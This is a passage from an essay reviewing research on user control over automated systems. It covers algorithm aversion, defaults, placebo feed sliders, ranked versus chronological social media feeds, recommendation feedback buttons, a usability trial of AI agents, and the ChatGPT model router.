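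The size of the premium also depends on the situation. *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020) found that, in simulated sales and card games, people were more satisfied with gains when they had a choice, but choice made no difference to how they felt about losses. *On the economic value of decision rights* (Meemann) found that people value the right to decide for its own sake, and that how much they value it depends on the stakes, the risk and whether they stand to gain or lose. A premium measured in an experiment with coloured shapes therefore may not apply to a decision about a mortgage.

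The shape-picking task also leaves out Maes's main reason for delegating, that people have too much to do. Picking a shape takes a moment, and the participants had nothing else to attend to. A better test of her argument would give people more decisions than they had time to make.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to another person's, so the premium also does not mean that people distrust programs. But people who take advice still make the decision, and the London participants were asked to give it up.

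### Two percentiles of control

People may accept a program more readily if they can change its answers. To test this, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They offered participants a statistical model that used the same facts and told everyone that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned participants a bigger bonus.

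In the first experiment, with 288 people, some had to choose between relying entirely on the model and relying entirely on themselves. Only 32% chose the model. Among people who could change each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. The second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted change:

| Largest change allowed | People who chose the model | Average change they made |
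|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Two percentiles is very little. Even if someone moved every forecast by the full amount in the right direction, the model's average error would only fall from 17.5 to 15.5. Yet people were almost as willing to use the model with this limit as with one five times as large, and most didn't use the full two percentiles.

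In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors on average than people who could not. This was because more of them used the model, which was more accurate than they were, and not because of the adjustments themselves.

A third experiment, with 818 people, shows this more clearly. In its first round, the experimenters decided how each person would use the model. People who had to accept its forecasts unchanged made significantly smaller errors than people who could change them freely, but were less satisfied. People who could change the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were as satisfied as those who could change them freely, and their errors were not significantly larger than the model's.

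In the second round, people chose their own method. The average error was 17.9 percentiles for those who made limited changes to the model's estimates, 18.2 for those who used the model alone, 20.3 for those who changed its estimates freely, and 24.5 for those who ignored it. The difference between the first two is not significant. Because people chose for themselves, some of the other differences may reflect who chose each method.

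Dietvorst and colleagues advise managers to let employees and customers make limited adjustments, which is sensible if the model is good. But they didn't test whether a token adjustment would also win people over to a much worse model, and a company with a bad model would have just as much reason to offer one. In a further experiment, permission to make small changes also raised people's willingness to use another person's forecasts, from 21% to 41%, so the effect isn't specific to algorithms.

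Everyone in the first two experiments could bypass the model, as Maes would have wanted, and those who did generally lost money. The forced use of the model in the third experiment is therefore some of the best evidence for an exception to her condition. That exception applies where there is a correct answer and the program is known to be better at finding it, and it concerns only the forecasters. The students whose ranks the model predicted had no say in any version, and if a college had used the forecasts, an error of 17.5 percentiles would have mattered much more to them than to the forecasters.

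### Sliders that do nothing

People who are nearly as happy with two percentiles of control as with ten might also be happy with controls that do nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues tested this on social media feeds in *The illusion of control* (2018), using an interview study and an online experiment. One control was a slider that appeared to set how popular the posts in a feed should be, but in one version it shuffled the posts at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

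This result cast doubt on measuring control by asking people how they feel, and it suggested an easy way for companies to please their users, but it has not held up well. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues repeated the test in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), with 762 people from a random sample of American households. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with no control, a working slider, a slider that shuffled the posts, or a button that swapped the first two threads.

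The 2018 slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new experiment, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points. The effect was just as small in an analysis of 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds.

Hsu and colleagues suggest that the difference came from how each feed showed posts. The 2018 feed showed ten at a time, so moving even the fake slider brought up new ones. The 2025 feed let people keep scrolling, so they could find more posts without touching the slider. If they are right, the fake slider in 2018 was useful because it gave people new posts, even though it didn't do what its label said.

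Most people in the main experiment did not use the slider, even though it was on the screen the whole time. The working version was used by 32% and the fake one by 28%. Among people browsing their own feeds, at least 60% used it. These were mostly paid volunteers from a different source, so the comparison is rough, but it is plausible that people use a control more when it affects something they care about.

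In this smaller group, people with a slider tended to feel more in control even if they never moved it, but they enjoyed the feed more only if they used the slider. An unused slider can apparently give users some of the feeling of control that Maes wanted them to have, but the slider has to work to help them bypass the feed's usual order.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with sliders for setting how much their age and location, searches, clicks, stated interests and friends should affect their recommendations. An icon on each video showed which kind of data had most affected its recommendation. The participants wanted this sort of influence, but interviews about a mock-up can't show how many of them would still adjust the sliders a month later.

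Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, replaced TikTok's automatic playback with a play button, and participants felt more in control of what they watched. Participants preferred a milder change that divided the feed into pages, although it had less effect on how much control they felt. Both changes altered what happens when the user does nothing, so no one had to find a setting.

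### The pull of the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard estimate of how strongly defaults affect people. It combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. According to Columbia Business School's summary, defaults shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. At the higher figure, if people would otherwise split evenly between two options, about 63% take an option when it is the default and about 37% when the other one is.

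Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep defaults, such as the default plan in a workplace pension. Leaving the plan takes *effort*, because the employee has to find a form and compare the alternatives. The default also carries *implied advice*, since employees may assume their employer picked a good plan. Psychologists call the third reason *endowment*. Once employees think of the plan as theirs, giving it up feels like a loss, and people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

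Designers need a different remedy for each mechanism. A one-click switch removes the effort of changing plans, but an employee who takes the default as a recommendation will still see no reason to click. Telling employees that the default plan pays the employer a commission would weaken the implied recommendation, but they would still have to fill out the form to switch.

Results vary widely around the average. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports that 98% of the variation among the combined results reflects real differences between studies instead of chance, and that many studies found no effect or the opposite one. Its experiments suggest that time is part of the explanation. The default had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly, but a trivial one or none when they took longer. This is a concern for software settings, because someone installing an app wants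 to use it and will rarely stop to think about how it sorts posts.

The published average may also be too high, because journals prefer striking results. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for this in a larger body of research on *nudges*, small changes to how a choice is presented. They estimated an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to treating that average as the main finding. The objection is a good one here, because an average over every kind of nudge can be close to zero even if defaults work well. But the figure of 0.68 could still be inflated.

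A default can matter a great deal even when everyone is free to change it. Suppose an app offers two feeds, A and B, and 60 out of 100 users would pick A if they thought about it. Anyone can switch in the settings, but only 30% of the people who would prefer the other feed do. If A is the default, 12 of the 40 people who prefer B switch, and 88 users end up with A. If B is the default, 18 of the 60 people who prefer A switch, and only those 18 end up with A. The company's choice of default therefore determines which feed 70 of the 100 users get, even though all of them can override it.

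More generally, let *a* be the share of users who prefer A, and *u* the share of people with the "wrong" default who switch:

Share with A when A is the default: 1 − u(1 − a)

Share with A when B is the default: u × a

Difference: 1 − u(1 − a) − ua = 1 − u

The company's influence depends only on what share of the people given the wrong default correct it, not on what users prefer overall. If fewer than half correct it, more of them end up with the default than with the option they wanted.

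The average effect in the 58 studies was a difference of about 27 percentage points, which by this formula would mean that 73% of people with the wrong default switched, much better than the 30% in the example. But a company can hide the alternative several menus down instead of putting both options on one page, as an experimenter can. The formula also assumes that people already know what they want. If they take the default as advice, it can change their preference, and they will never appear among the people who failed to switch.

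A company could estimate *u* by asking a random sample of new users to choose a feed with nothing selected in advance, then comparing their choices with everyone else's settings. This would be much better evidence of whether users have control than the existence of a switch is.

### Thirty-one people and two agents

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) asked ordinary users to try two agents, OpenAI's Operator and its rival Manus. Both carry out a typed request over many steps, using a web browser and other software while the user watches.

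The 31 participants came from the United States. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. In an hour-long video call, each tried two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday with flights and somewhere to stay, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. The researchers picked simple tasks they knew the agents could do.

People generally finished the tasks and liked the agents. These are the average scores on a standard usability questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 100:

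| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a holiday | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Spending $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Making slides | 69.8 | 90.6 |

Each score comes from only 9 to 13 people, so the differences between the products are uncertain. One participant said the slides would have taken weeks to make by hand. Maes wanted untrained people to have this kind of help.

The same people also had a lot of trouble, which Shome and colleagues sort into five barriers. People couldn't tell what the agents could do, so they worried about getting the first request exactly right. The agents required trust too early, for example by asking for passwords, and didn't adjust to how closely each person wanted to be involved. They also produced more text than people could follow and were bad at detecting when they were stuck.

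Some of this happened because the agents didn't ask people what they wanted. One person complained that the agent had not asked whether they wanted one bed or two. Another requested slides about bats and got photographs with hardly any text, which only an expert on bats could have presented. Horvitz's rule for when to ask would have helped both of them, since answering a short question is much less trouble than ending up with the wrong hotel room or a useless talk.

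Both products had an override, a "Take Over" button that let the user operate the agent's computer and then hand it back. This satisfies Maes's condition in principle, but people didn't always understand it. When Operator asked one participant to take over and sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought they were supposed to make the slides, and complained that it was "throwing the job back at me". Others wished for a pause or stop button. Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one error, such as a website that blocked Operator as a bot. Operator often froze without a message, and some people didn't realise anything had gone wrong, so they had no reason to step in.

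Many participants wanted to choose their flights themselves. Their preferences about air miles, stops and departure times depended on one another in ways that were hard to write down. This supports Shneiderman's case for letting people pick from a visible list.

The trial has two large gaps as a test of Maes's case. Nobody did the tasks without an agent, so the results can't show whether delegating saved time or produced a better holiday. And Maes's agents were supposed to learn a person's habits over weeks, whereas Operator and Manus started with no information about the participants. The trial therefore tested delegation by instruction, and provides little evidence about software that has already learned its user's needs, such as how many beds to book.

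OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT Agent and later introduced dots. Newer agents are far more capable, so the freezing is probably the most dated part of the trial. Other problems don't depend much on ability. A better agent still has to find out what its owner wants, and a pause button is less useful when the owner is away.

Shome and colleagues recommend letting people edit the agent's plan before it starts and return to saved checkpoints. Editing the plan suits people who are away while the agent works. Checkpoints work for slides but not for a plane ticket the agent has already bought.

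### The case against more control

Staying in control takes attention. One participant in the agent trial called the volume of output "almost an overwhelming amount of information", and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that some choices are so tiresome that people are relieved when someone else makes them. The usual reply is that people offered a choice don't have to make it. A feed can start with a sensible order and have one visible switch to change it. Most people may ignore the switch, so the company still has a duty to choose a good default, but that doesn't justify removing the switch for everyone else.

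People also use control badly. Unrestricted adjustments made the forecasts of students' ranks worse, and the participants in London gave up about 70 pence a round by guessing for themselves. But in both experiments the program had at least as much information as the person. Dietvorst and colleagues note that forecasters with important information that a model lacks can improve its forecasts. A person choosing a film usually has such information, because they know what they feel like watching, and their choice can't be marked wrong against a test score. The objection to user control is much stronger for medical doses, which is why Shneiderman's pain pump has limits.

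Control may also make people careless. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with finer control over who could see their information decided to share more of it. They also describe Facebook users who thought that turning off certain personalised advertisements would stop the company from tracking them.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Having a choice rarely made them feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances. Together with the tiny effect of the fake slider in 2025, this makes it doubtful that choice alone reassures people.

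But someone choosing between two lottery tickets can work out that both have the same chance of winning, while a Facebook user who changes a setting can't see what the company then does with their data and has to rely on the label. Shneiderman's old requirement that every action have an immediately visible effect would help, because a reader who moves a slider and sees the posts change can judge whether it works. If a setting governs what happens on a company's servers, an outside inspector has to check it.

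## Field studies of ranked feeds and their controls

Outside researchers can rarely inspect the software that ranks a social media feed, so they mostly study it from the user's side. They change the feed for some people and compare them with others, or they run their own accounts and record what appears. Their experiments confirm that ranking keeps people on a platform longer, and suggest that its effects can continue after someone turns it off. The buttons for correcting a ranked feed work mainly for people who find them and use them repeatedly.

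### From candidate posts to a feed

When someone opens a ranked feed, the company's software gathers candidate posts from accounts the person follows and accounts they don't. It then predicts how likely the person is to react to each post in various ways. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of reaction, such as retweeting a post, replying to it, or lingering on it for at least two minutes. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results to get the post's score, and puts the post with the highest score at the top.

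Suppose a feed ranks posts using only likes and replies. A like has a weight of 1, and the company is deciding whether to give a reply a weight of 1 or 5. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| A local news report | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
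| An insult aimed at a politician | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The photo comes first and the insult last when replies have the lower weight. Switching to the higher weight reverses the order, although the posts and the reader are the same. The insult overtakes the photo once a reply counts for more than two and a half likes. A reader who finds the insult at the top can't tell whether it is there because of their own habits or because the company changed the weight.

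A reader's response to a post affects the feed's later predictions, so someone who replies to an insult, even to object to it, may get more insults. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) model this loop between ranking and behaviour in *Ranking for Engagement* and argue that it fuels misinformation and polarization.

A chronological feed needs no predictions. It shows the latest posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

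### Turning the ranking off

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early comparison of ranked and chronological feeds, with Meta's cooperation, during the 2020 US election. They gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in place of the ranked one. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

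That result weakens the case that chronological feeds are healthier, because Meta's ranking had apparently kept some untrustworthy posts out of view. The result also seemed to show that ranking had no political effect.

Twitter's randomised experiments had also found that people spend more time on the platform with a ranked feed. But people can spend a long time on things they would rather not see. To find out what users wanted to see, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers also obtained the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

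The ranked tweets were more emotional and more hostile to the other political side, and they left readers feeling worse about that side. Readers did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked. The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets people said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more of what its readers already agreed with.

Survey answers have their own bias, since people may claim to want more serious reading than they would get through. Judging twenty tweets in a questionnaire is also very different from scrolling through a feed. Still, the experiment makes it hard to treat time spent as proof that people are getting what they want.

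*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on X. The researchers worked without the company's help in the summer of 2023, when X offered a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed in separate tabs. They paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Because some participants had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning ranking on and turning it off.

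| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Chronological to ranked | Stayed ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

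Only turning ranking on made a significant difference, and it did so in every row. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, people who switched to the ranked feed moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. People who left the ranked feed had an estimated change of 0.02, also in a conservative direction and not significant. If the effect were simply reversible, they should have moved about as far the other way as the first group. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the opposing one.

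Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people followed. The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists, and people who were new to it began following conservative ones. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so those activists' posts would still appear there. To check this, the researchers compared people's chronological feeds afterwards. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher among people who had been moved to the ranked feed.

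This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect in 2020. They turned ranking off for people who had used ranked feeds for years, and those people still followed the accounts that ranking had led them to.

The asymmetry could also have arisen because participants had chosen their original feeds, and people who go out of their way to avoid ranking may react to it differently from people who never minded it. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may have differed in ways the survey did not measure. Most participants also self-reported whether they had kept to the assigned tab, and 85% said they mostly or always had. The political direction of the effect was found on X in 2023 and is little evidence of what would happen on other platforms.

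### Other ways to rank

Companies can also keep ranking and change what they rank for. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A browser extension altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. One ranking added posts from credible news organisations. Another promoted posts that software had rated as compassionate or well reasoned, and demoted insults and outrage.

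Taken together, the five versions narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with the added news and with posts that contradicted political stereotypes. These effects are very small, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes, so a single result at the 5% level could be due to chance. An earlier ten-day experiment on X had found a similar narrowing, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

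More surprisingly, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. On desktop computers, at least, X's own ranking evidently didn't hold people's attention best. A company therefore can't assume that every change to its ranking will lose it business.

Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment, involving about 20 million posts, that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a "diversified" feed. The diversified feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to the few people who post constantly. It reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

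In both experiments, the researchers decided what the feed should promote. The feed may have improved, but participants had no more control over it than before.

### What a few weeks cannot show

Ranking still affects what people see after they switch to a chronological feed. As *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out, their friends still use ranked feeds and reshare what they find there. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) counts about 7,400 followed accounts and 4,800 unfollowed ones in the chronological versions of Twitter feeds from February 2023. The unfollowed accounts appeared through retweets.

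People who write posts don't change their behaviour when a few thousand readers switch to a different ranking. If a platform stopped rewarding outrage for everyone, politicians and journalists might write differently, but an experiment on individual readers can't measure that. Stray and colleagues expect such changes to increase the benefits of better ranking. That is plausible, though people who write for attention might also learn to game the new ranking.

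Seven weeks may also be too short. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. The timing of an experiment matters too. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate that, with a chronological feed, people would on average have engaged less and spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already followed. But in about a third of the months, they would have engaged more. An experiment run in one of those months could give the wrong impression of how ranking affects engagement.

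### Above or below the interface

Shneiderman conceded in 1997 that software may adapt out of the user's sight if its results stay predictable. Some of what a feed does meets that condition. For example, loading the next video in advance changes only how long the viewer waits.

Ranking changes which posts users see. In the X experiment, news organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in chronological feeds and 11.3% of those in ranked feeds. The share written by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The average post in a ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as the average post in a chronological feed. Someone who followed several newspapers to keep up with events would have seen much less of them, without any notice on the screen.

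Users of a chronological feed can't predict what their friends will write, but they know the rule that orders the posts. If they scroll back through yesterday and find nothing from a friend, the friend didn't post. In a ranked feed, the friend may have posted five times without any of the posts appearing. Scrolling and the buttons work as before, but the posts they bring up no longer follow a rule the user knows, so ranking makes the interface less predictable even though it operates beneath it.

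The changes in whom people follow make this worse. Following an account is the most direct control people have over a feed, and ranking affects how they use it. When a person turns ranking off, the feed still draws on a list of accounts that was partly shaped by ranking.

A feed could stay in chronological order and mark the posts its reader would probably like, as one version of Maes's personalised newspaper did with articles. This would suit someone who follows eighty accounts better than someone who follows three thousand.

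### Do the buttons work?

Most people who dislike something in a ranked feed want to see less of it, not to turn off the ranking, and platforms have long offered buttons for that. In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers and published the results as *Does this button work?*. Volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined whether their clicks sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, none. The researchers then checked whether YouTube went on to recommend similar videos.

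Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used simulated users. Each of 139 automated accounts watched 40 videos on one subject, such as atheism or right-wing politics, then tried up to 40 times to remove that subject from its recommendations using a single method. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran a similar study on TikTok's mobile app. They also found a way to copy an account's viewing history, so that they could treat identical accounts differently.

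The table shows by how much each control reduced unwanted recommendations.

| Control | YouTube, volunteers | YouTube homepage, simulated users | TikTok, simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% | – |
| Removing a video from the watch history | 29% | 77% | – |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 30% to 45% | – |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% | 84% |
| Skipping the videos | – | – | 48% |

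The columns are based on different comparisons. Mozilla compared volunteers with its control group, Liu and colleagues compared each account's homepage before and after, and Kaplan and colleagues compared accounts that rejected cooking videos with accounts that kept watching them. Tubefilter (2022) reports the rates behind Mozilla's percentages: 39% of recommendations were bad in the control group, and 22% with the most effective button. These rates cover only pairs of videos that Mozilla had classed as "high-risk", not all recommendations on YouTube.

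Even so, "Not interested" looks nearly useless in Mozilla's YouTube test and excellent in the test with simulated users. This is most likely because the simulated users rejected one subject repeatedly and watched nothing else in the meantime. Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube normally, and some probably watched videos much like the ones they had rejected. One volunteer told Mozilla, "Eventually it always comes back." The button can therefore disappoint nearly everyone even though it works well when used as the simulated users did.

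None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations that YouTube showed beside a video. Liu and colleagues collected those recommendations while playing a video on the unwanted subject, so related suggestions were to be expected.

People also have to know that a button exists. Liu and colleagues estimated from a survey that 44% of American adults who used YouTube had never heard of "Not interested". Nearly everyone knew about "Dislike", one of the weaker methods. Among people who had got unwanted recommendations and knew about "Not interested", 83% had used it. TikTok's version appears only when someone holds a finger down on the video or opens the "Share" menu, where few people would look for a way to see less of something.

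Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether an unwanted topic comes back. Some accounts rejected cooking, fitness or sports betting over 200 videos, then began watching the topic again. Compared with accounts that kept rejecting it, they received significantly more of it in 11 of 15 runs if they had only skipped the videos, and in 5 of 15 if they had used "Not interested". This is hard to call a malfunction when a person starts watching cooking videos again, since they may well want them. It is a serious defect for someone trying to give up gambling. They need betting videos to stay away even if they lapse and watch some, and "Not interested" doesn't guarantee that.

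### Telling the feed what to show

Companies have recently added controls that work on topics instead of single posts. In December 2025, Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" for Reels, its short videos. Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025) explains that users tap an icon to read an AI-written summary of their recent viewing, such as "creativity, sports hype, fitness motivation, and skateboarding". They can ask for more or less of any topic, or type in a very specific topic. Search Engine Land compares the feature with TikTok's existing Manage Topics tool.

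Instagram opened the feature to English-language users worldwide the following month. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter who tried it was surprised by how quickly the feed seemed to adjust, although the software labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. Users could not ask for fewer advertisements.

Meta's *User Control*, a list of settings that the company updated in March 2026, includes "Dear Algo", which lets people tell the feed which topics to show more or less of. On Threads, Meta's rival to X, people can build a feed from topics or accounts they choose. They can also decide whether Meta recommends political content to them, and can hide suggested posts for 30 days at a time.

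"Your Algorithm" combines the visible user model that Maes wanted in 1997 with something like Shneiderman's control panel, but the user can edit only the topics. In the three-post example, someone could ask for less politics, and the insult might disappear. But they could not make replies count for less, so an equally provocative post about football could take its place. Wu and colleagues, who tested the mock-up of TikTok with sliders, object that existing controls are often blunt on/off switches. Their mock-up also included a diary showing how a person's past actions had changed their recommendations, which would help people tell whether a setting had worked.

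Good figures on how many people use the new controls are hard to find. Social Media Today's *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English speaking users* predicted that most people wouldn't use the option, as with earlier privacy settings, but gave no numbers. The most useful figure comes from the experiment on X, in which 24% of the active users who took part had already been using the chronological feed. They tended to be slightly older and better educated than the rest. For a setting that isn't the default, 24% is a lot, and X probably helped by putting the choice in a tab at the top of the screen. The other 76% may have preferred ranking or may never have thought about it.

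### Should people be able to turn it off for good?

The platforms have a reasonable case for ranking. People use ranked feeds more, and many follow too many accounts to read everything. A chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts most often, one of the faults the diversified feed at Northwestern was designed to correct. Ranking also doesn't have to rely on clicks. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies already predict how users would answer survey questions about a post, and that using these predictions can make people more likely to stay.

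YouTube has made a less convincing argument. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its controls deliberately do not remove whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That might be a reason to warn someone who is about to block every opposing opinion, but it is a poor reason to show betting videos to someone who has asked not to see them. The argument is also odd because YouTube already selects videos by what each viewer has watched before.

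These arguments support offering ranked feeds, and perhaps making them the default, but they don't justify denying users a lasting way to turn ranking off. Maes's bypass condition needs no exception here, because reading friends' posts in chronological order doesn't let anyone harm others, as switching off a fraud detector could. The company can still remove spam and illegal posts before anyone sees the feed, and EU law already requires the largest platforms to offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling.

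Few people might use a lasting opt-out, but in that case the company would lose little by offering one. It would matter most to people with a strong reason to avoid what ranking tends to show them, and settings that expire serve them badly. Someone who hides suggested posts for 30 days has to do it again every month. A chronological tab is better if the app opens on it next time. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* tells people who want the newest reels first to click "Following", which is easy but becomes tiresome when repeated several times a day.

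A permanent off switch for ranking would still leave people with the accounts they had begun to follow because of it. Platforms could record which accounts each person first saw through a recommendation, and show people that list when they turn ranking off so they can decide which accounts to keep.

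## The ChatGPT model router: a choice removed and restored

Readers of a ranked feed can at least see who wrote each post, but chatbot users often can't see which AI model wrote an answer. A model router is software that chooses which model answers each message. OpenAI built one into ChatGPT in August 2025, when the service had about 700 million weekly users, and removed most of it over the next thirteen months.

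### Two changes on one day

Before the router, people who paid for ChatGPT chose a model from a menu. Some models answered at once. Others, called *reasoning models*, worked through a problem before replying and were slower and more expensive to run. The names were little help, so users had to know that o3 was a reasoning model, that GPT-4o wasn't, and that o4-mini was not a small version of GPT-4o. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the menu a "very confusing mess".

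On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, where it consisted of quick and slow models and a router that chose among them. Paying users could still select GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version, by hand, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). But the company withdrew its older models without warning, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days.

The backlash therefore combined two complaints. Some people found the router opaque and unreliable. Even Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose laboratory studies routing, could only guess how it worked. He told Goldman he suspected it sometimes split one question between two models and joined answers that didn't quite agree. Other people wanted GPT-4o back, and improving the router would not have given them that.

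OpenAI gave way on both within five days. On 12 August it let people choose between "Fast", "Thinking" and "Auto", which kept the router, and it returned GPT-4o to the menu for paying users. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Users could now also see which model had answered by hovering over the "Regenerate" button, The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

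Platformer argued that AI companies should give users control and, where they can't, at least show what the software has done. Paying users could now bypass the router, as Maes would have wanted, and check its choices, but free users could not get GPT-4o back.

### Seven per cent

Soon after the launch, Altman published figures on the router's effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the cheaper of the two main paid plans at the time.

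People could choose a reasoning model by hand before the router was introduced and after it was removed, but hardly any free users did. If the router was right about who needed a reasoning model, fewer than one in seven of the free users who needed one had been choosing it themselves, as had about 29% of the Plus users who needed one. As with other defaults, the company's setting determined whether most people got a reasoning model.

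That calculation probably overstates how many people were missing out. The router's choice wasn't always the one the user would have made, since someone who wanted a quick recipe would not have wanted a long wait. GPT-5 was also new, so people were trying it out, and some Plus subscribers in the 24% had selected "Thinking" themselves. Still, curiosity is unlikely to explain a sevenfold rise among free users.

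The Decoder observes that most users don't know that ChatGPT has several models, and that those who do often can't tell which suits a given question. The best argument for the router is that it gave people without training help they would not have known to ask for. Maes made a similar argument for agents in 1997.

On average, the router moved questions to more expensive models, since the use of reasoning models rose in both groups. Some users had suspected the opposite in August 2025, that OpenAI was using the router to push expensive questions onto cheap models. But a subscriber who had chosen o3 for everything could easily have received less reasoning than before, especially since OpenAI at first sharply cut the number of reasoning requests it allowed paying customers. The router could save OpenAI money on heavy users and still cost it a great deal more on everyone else.

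### Three explanations for the reversal

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its low-cost Go plan. Their messages went to GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they picked "Thinking" from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

OpenAI wrote that it had made the change "to maximize choice". This is hard to accept, because free users could already choose "Thinking", so they gained no new option and lost the automatic one. To maximise choice, OpenAI could have kept automatic switching as a setting, as it did for paying customers. It gave a better reason to WIRED, the magazine that first reported the change, saying that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat. If so, OpenAI was correcting a default that people disliked, which is a good reason to change it.

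An unnamed source also told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. This is one person's account, but it fits other things OpenAI did. The company added an "Answer now" button that cuts the model's reasoning short, and in January 2026 it shortened the standard thinking time after observing that users preferred faster responses. The source and the company may have been describing the same data, since people leaving when answers are slow could be interpreted as either a preference for speed or lost engagement.

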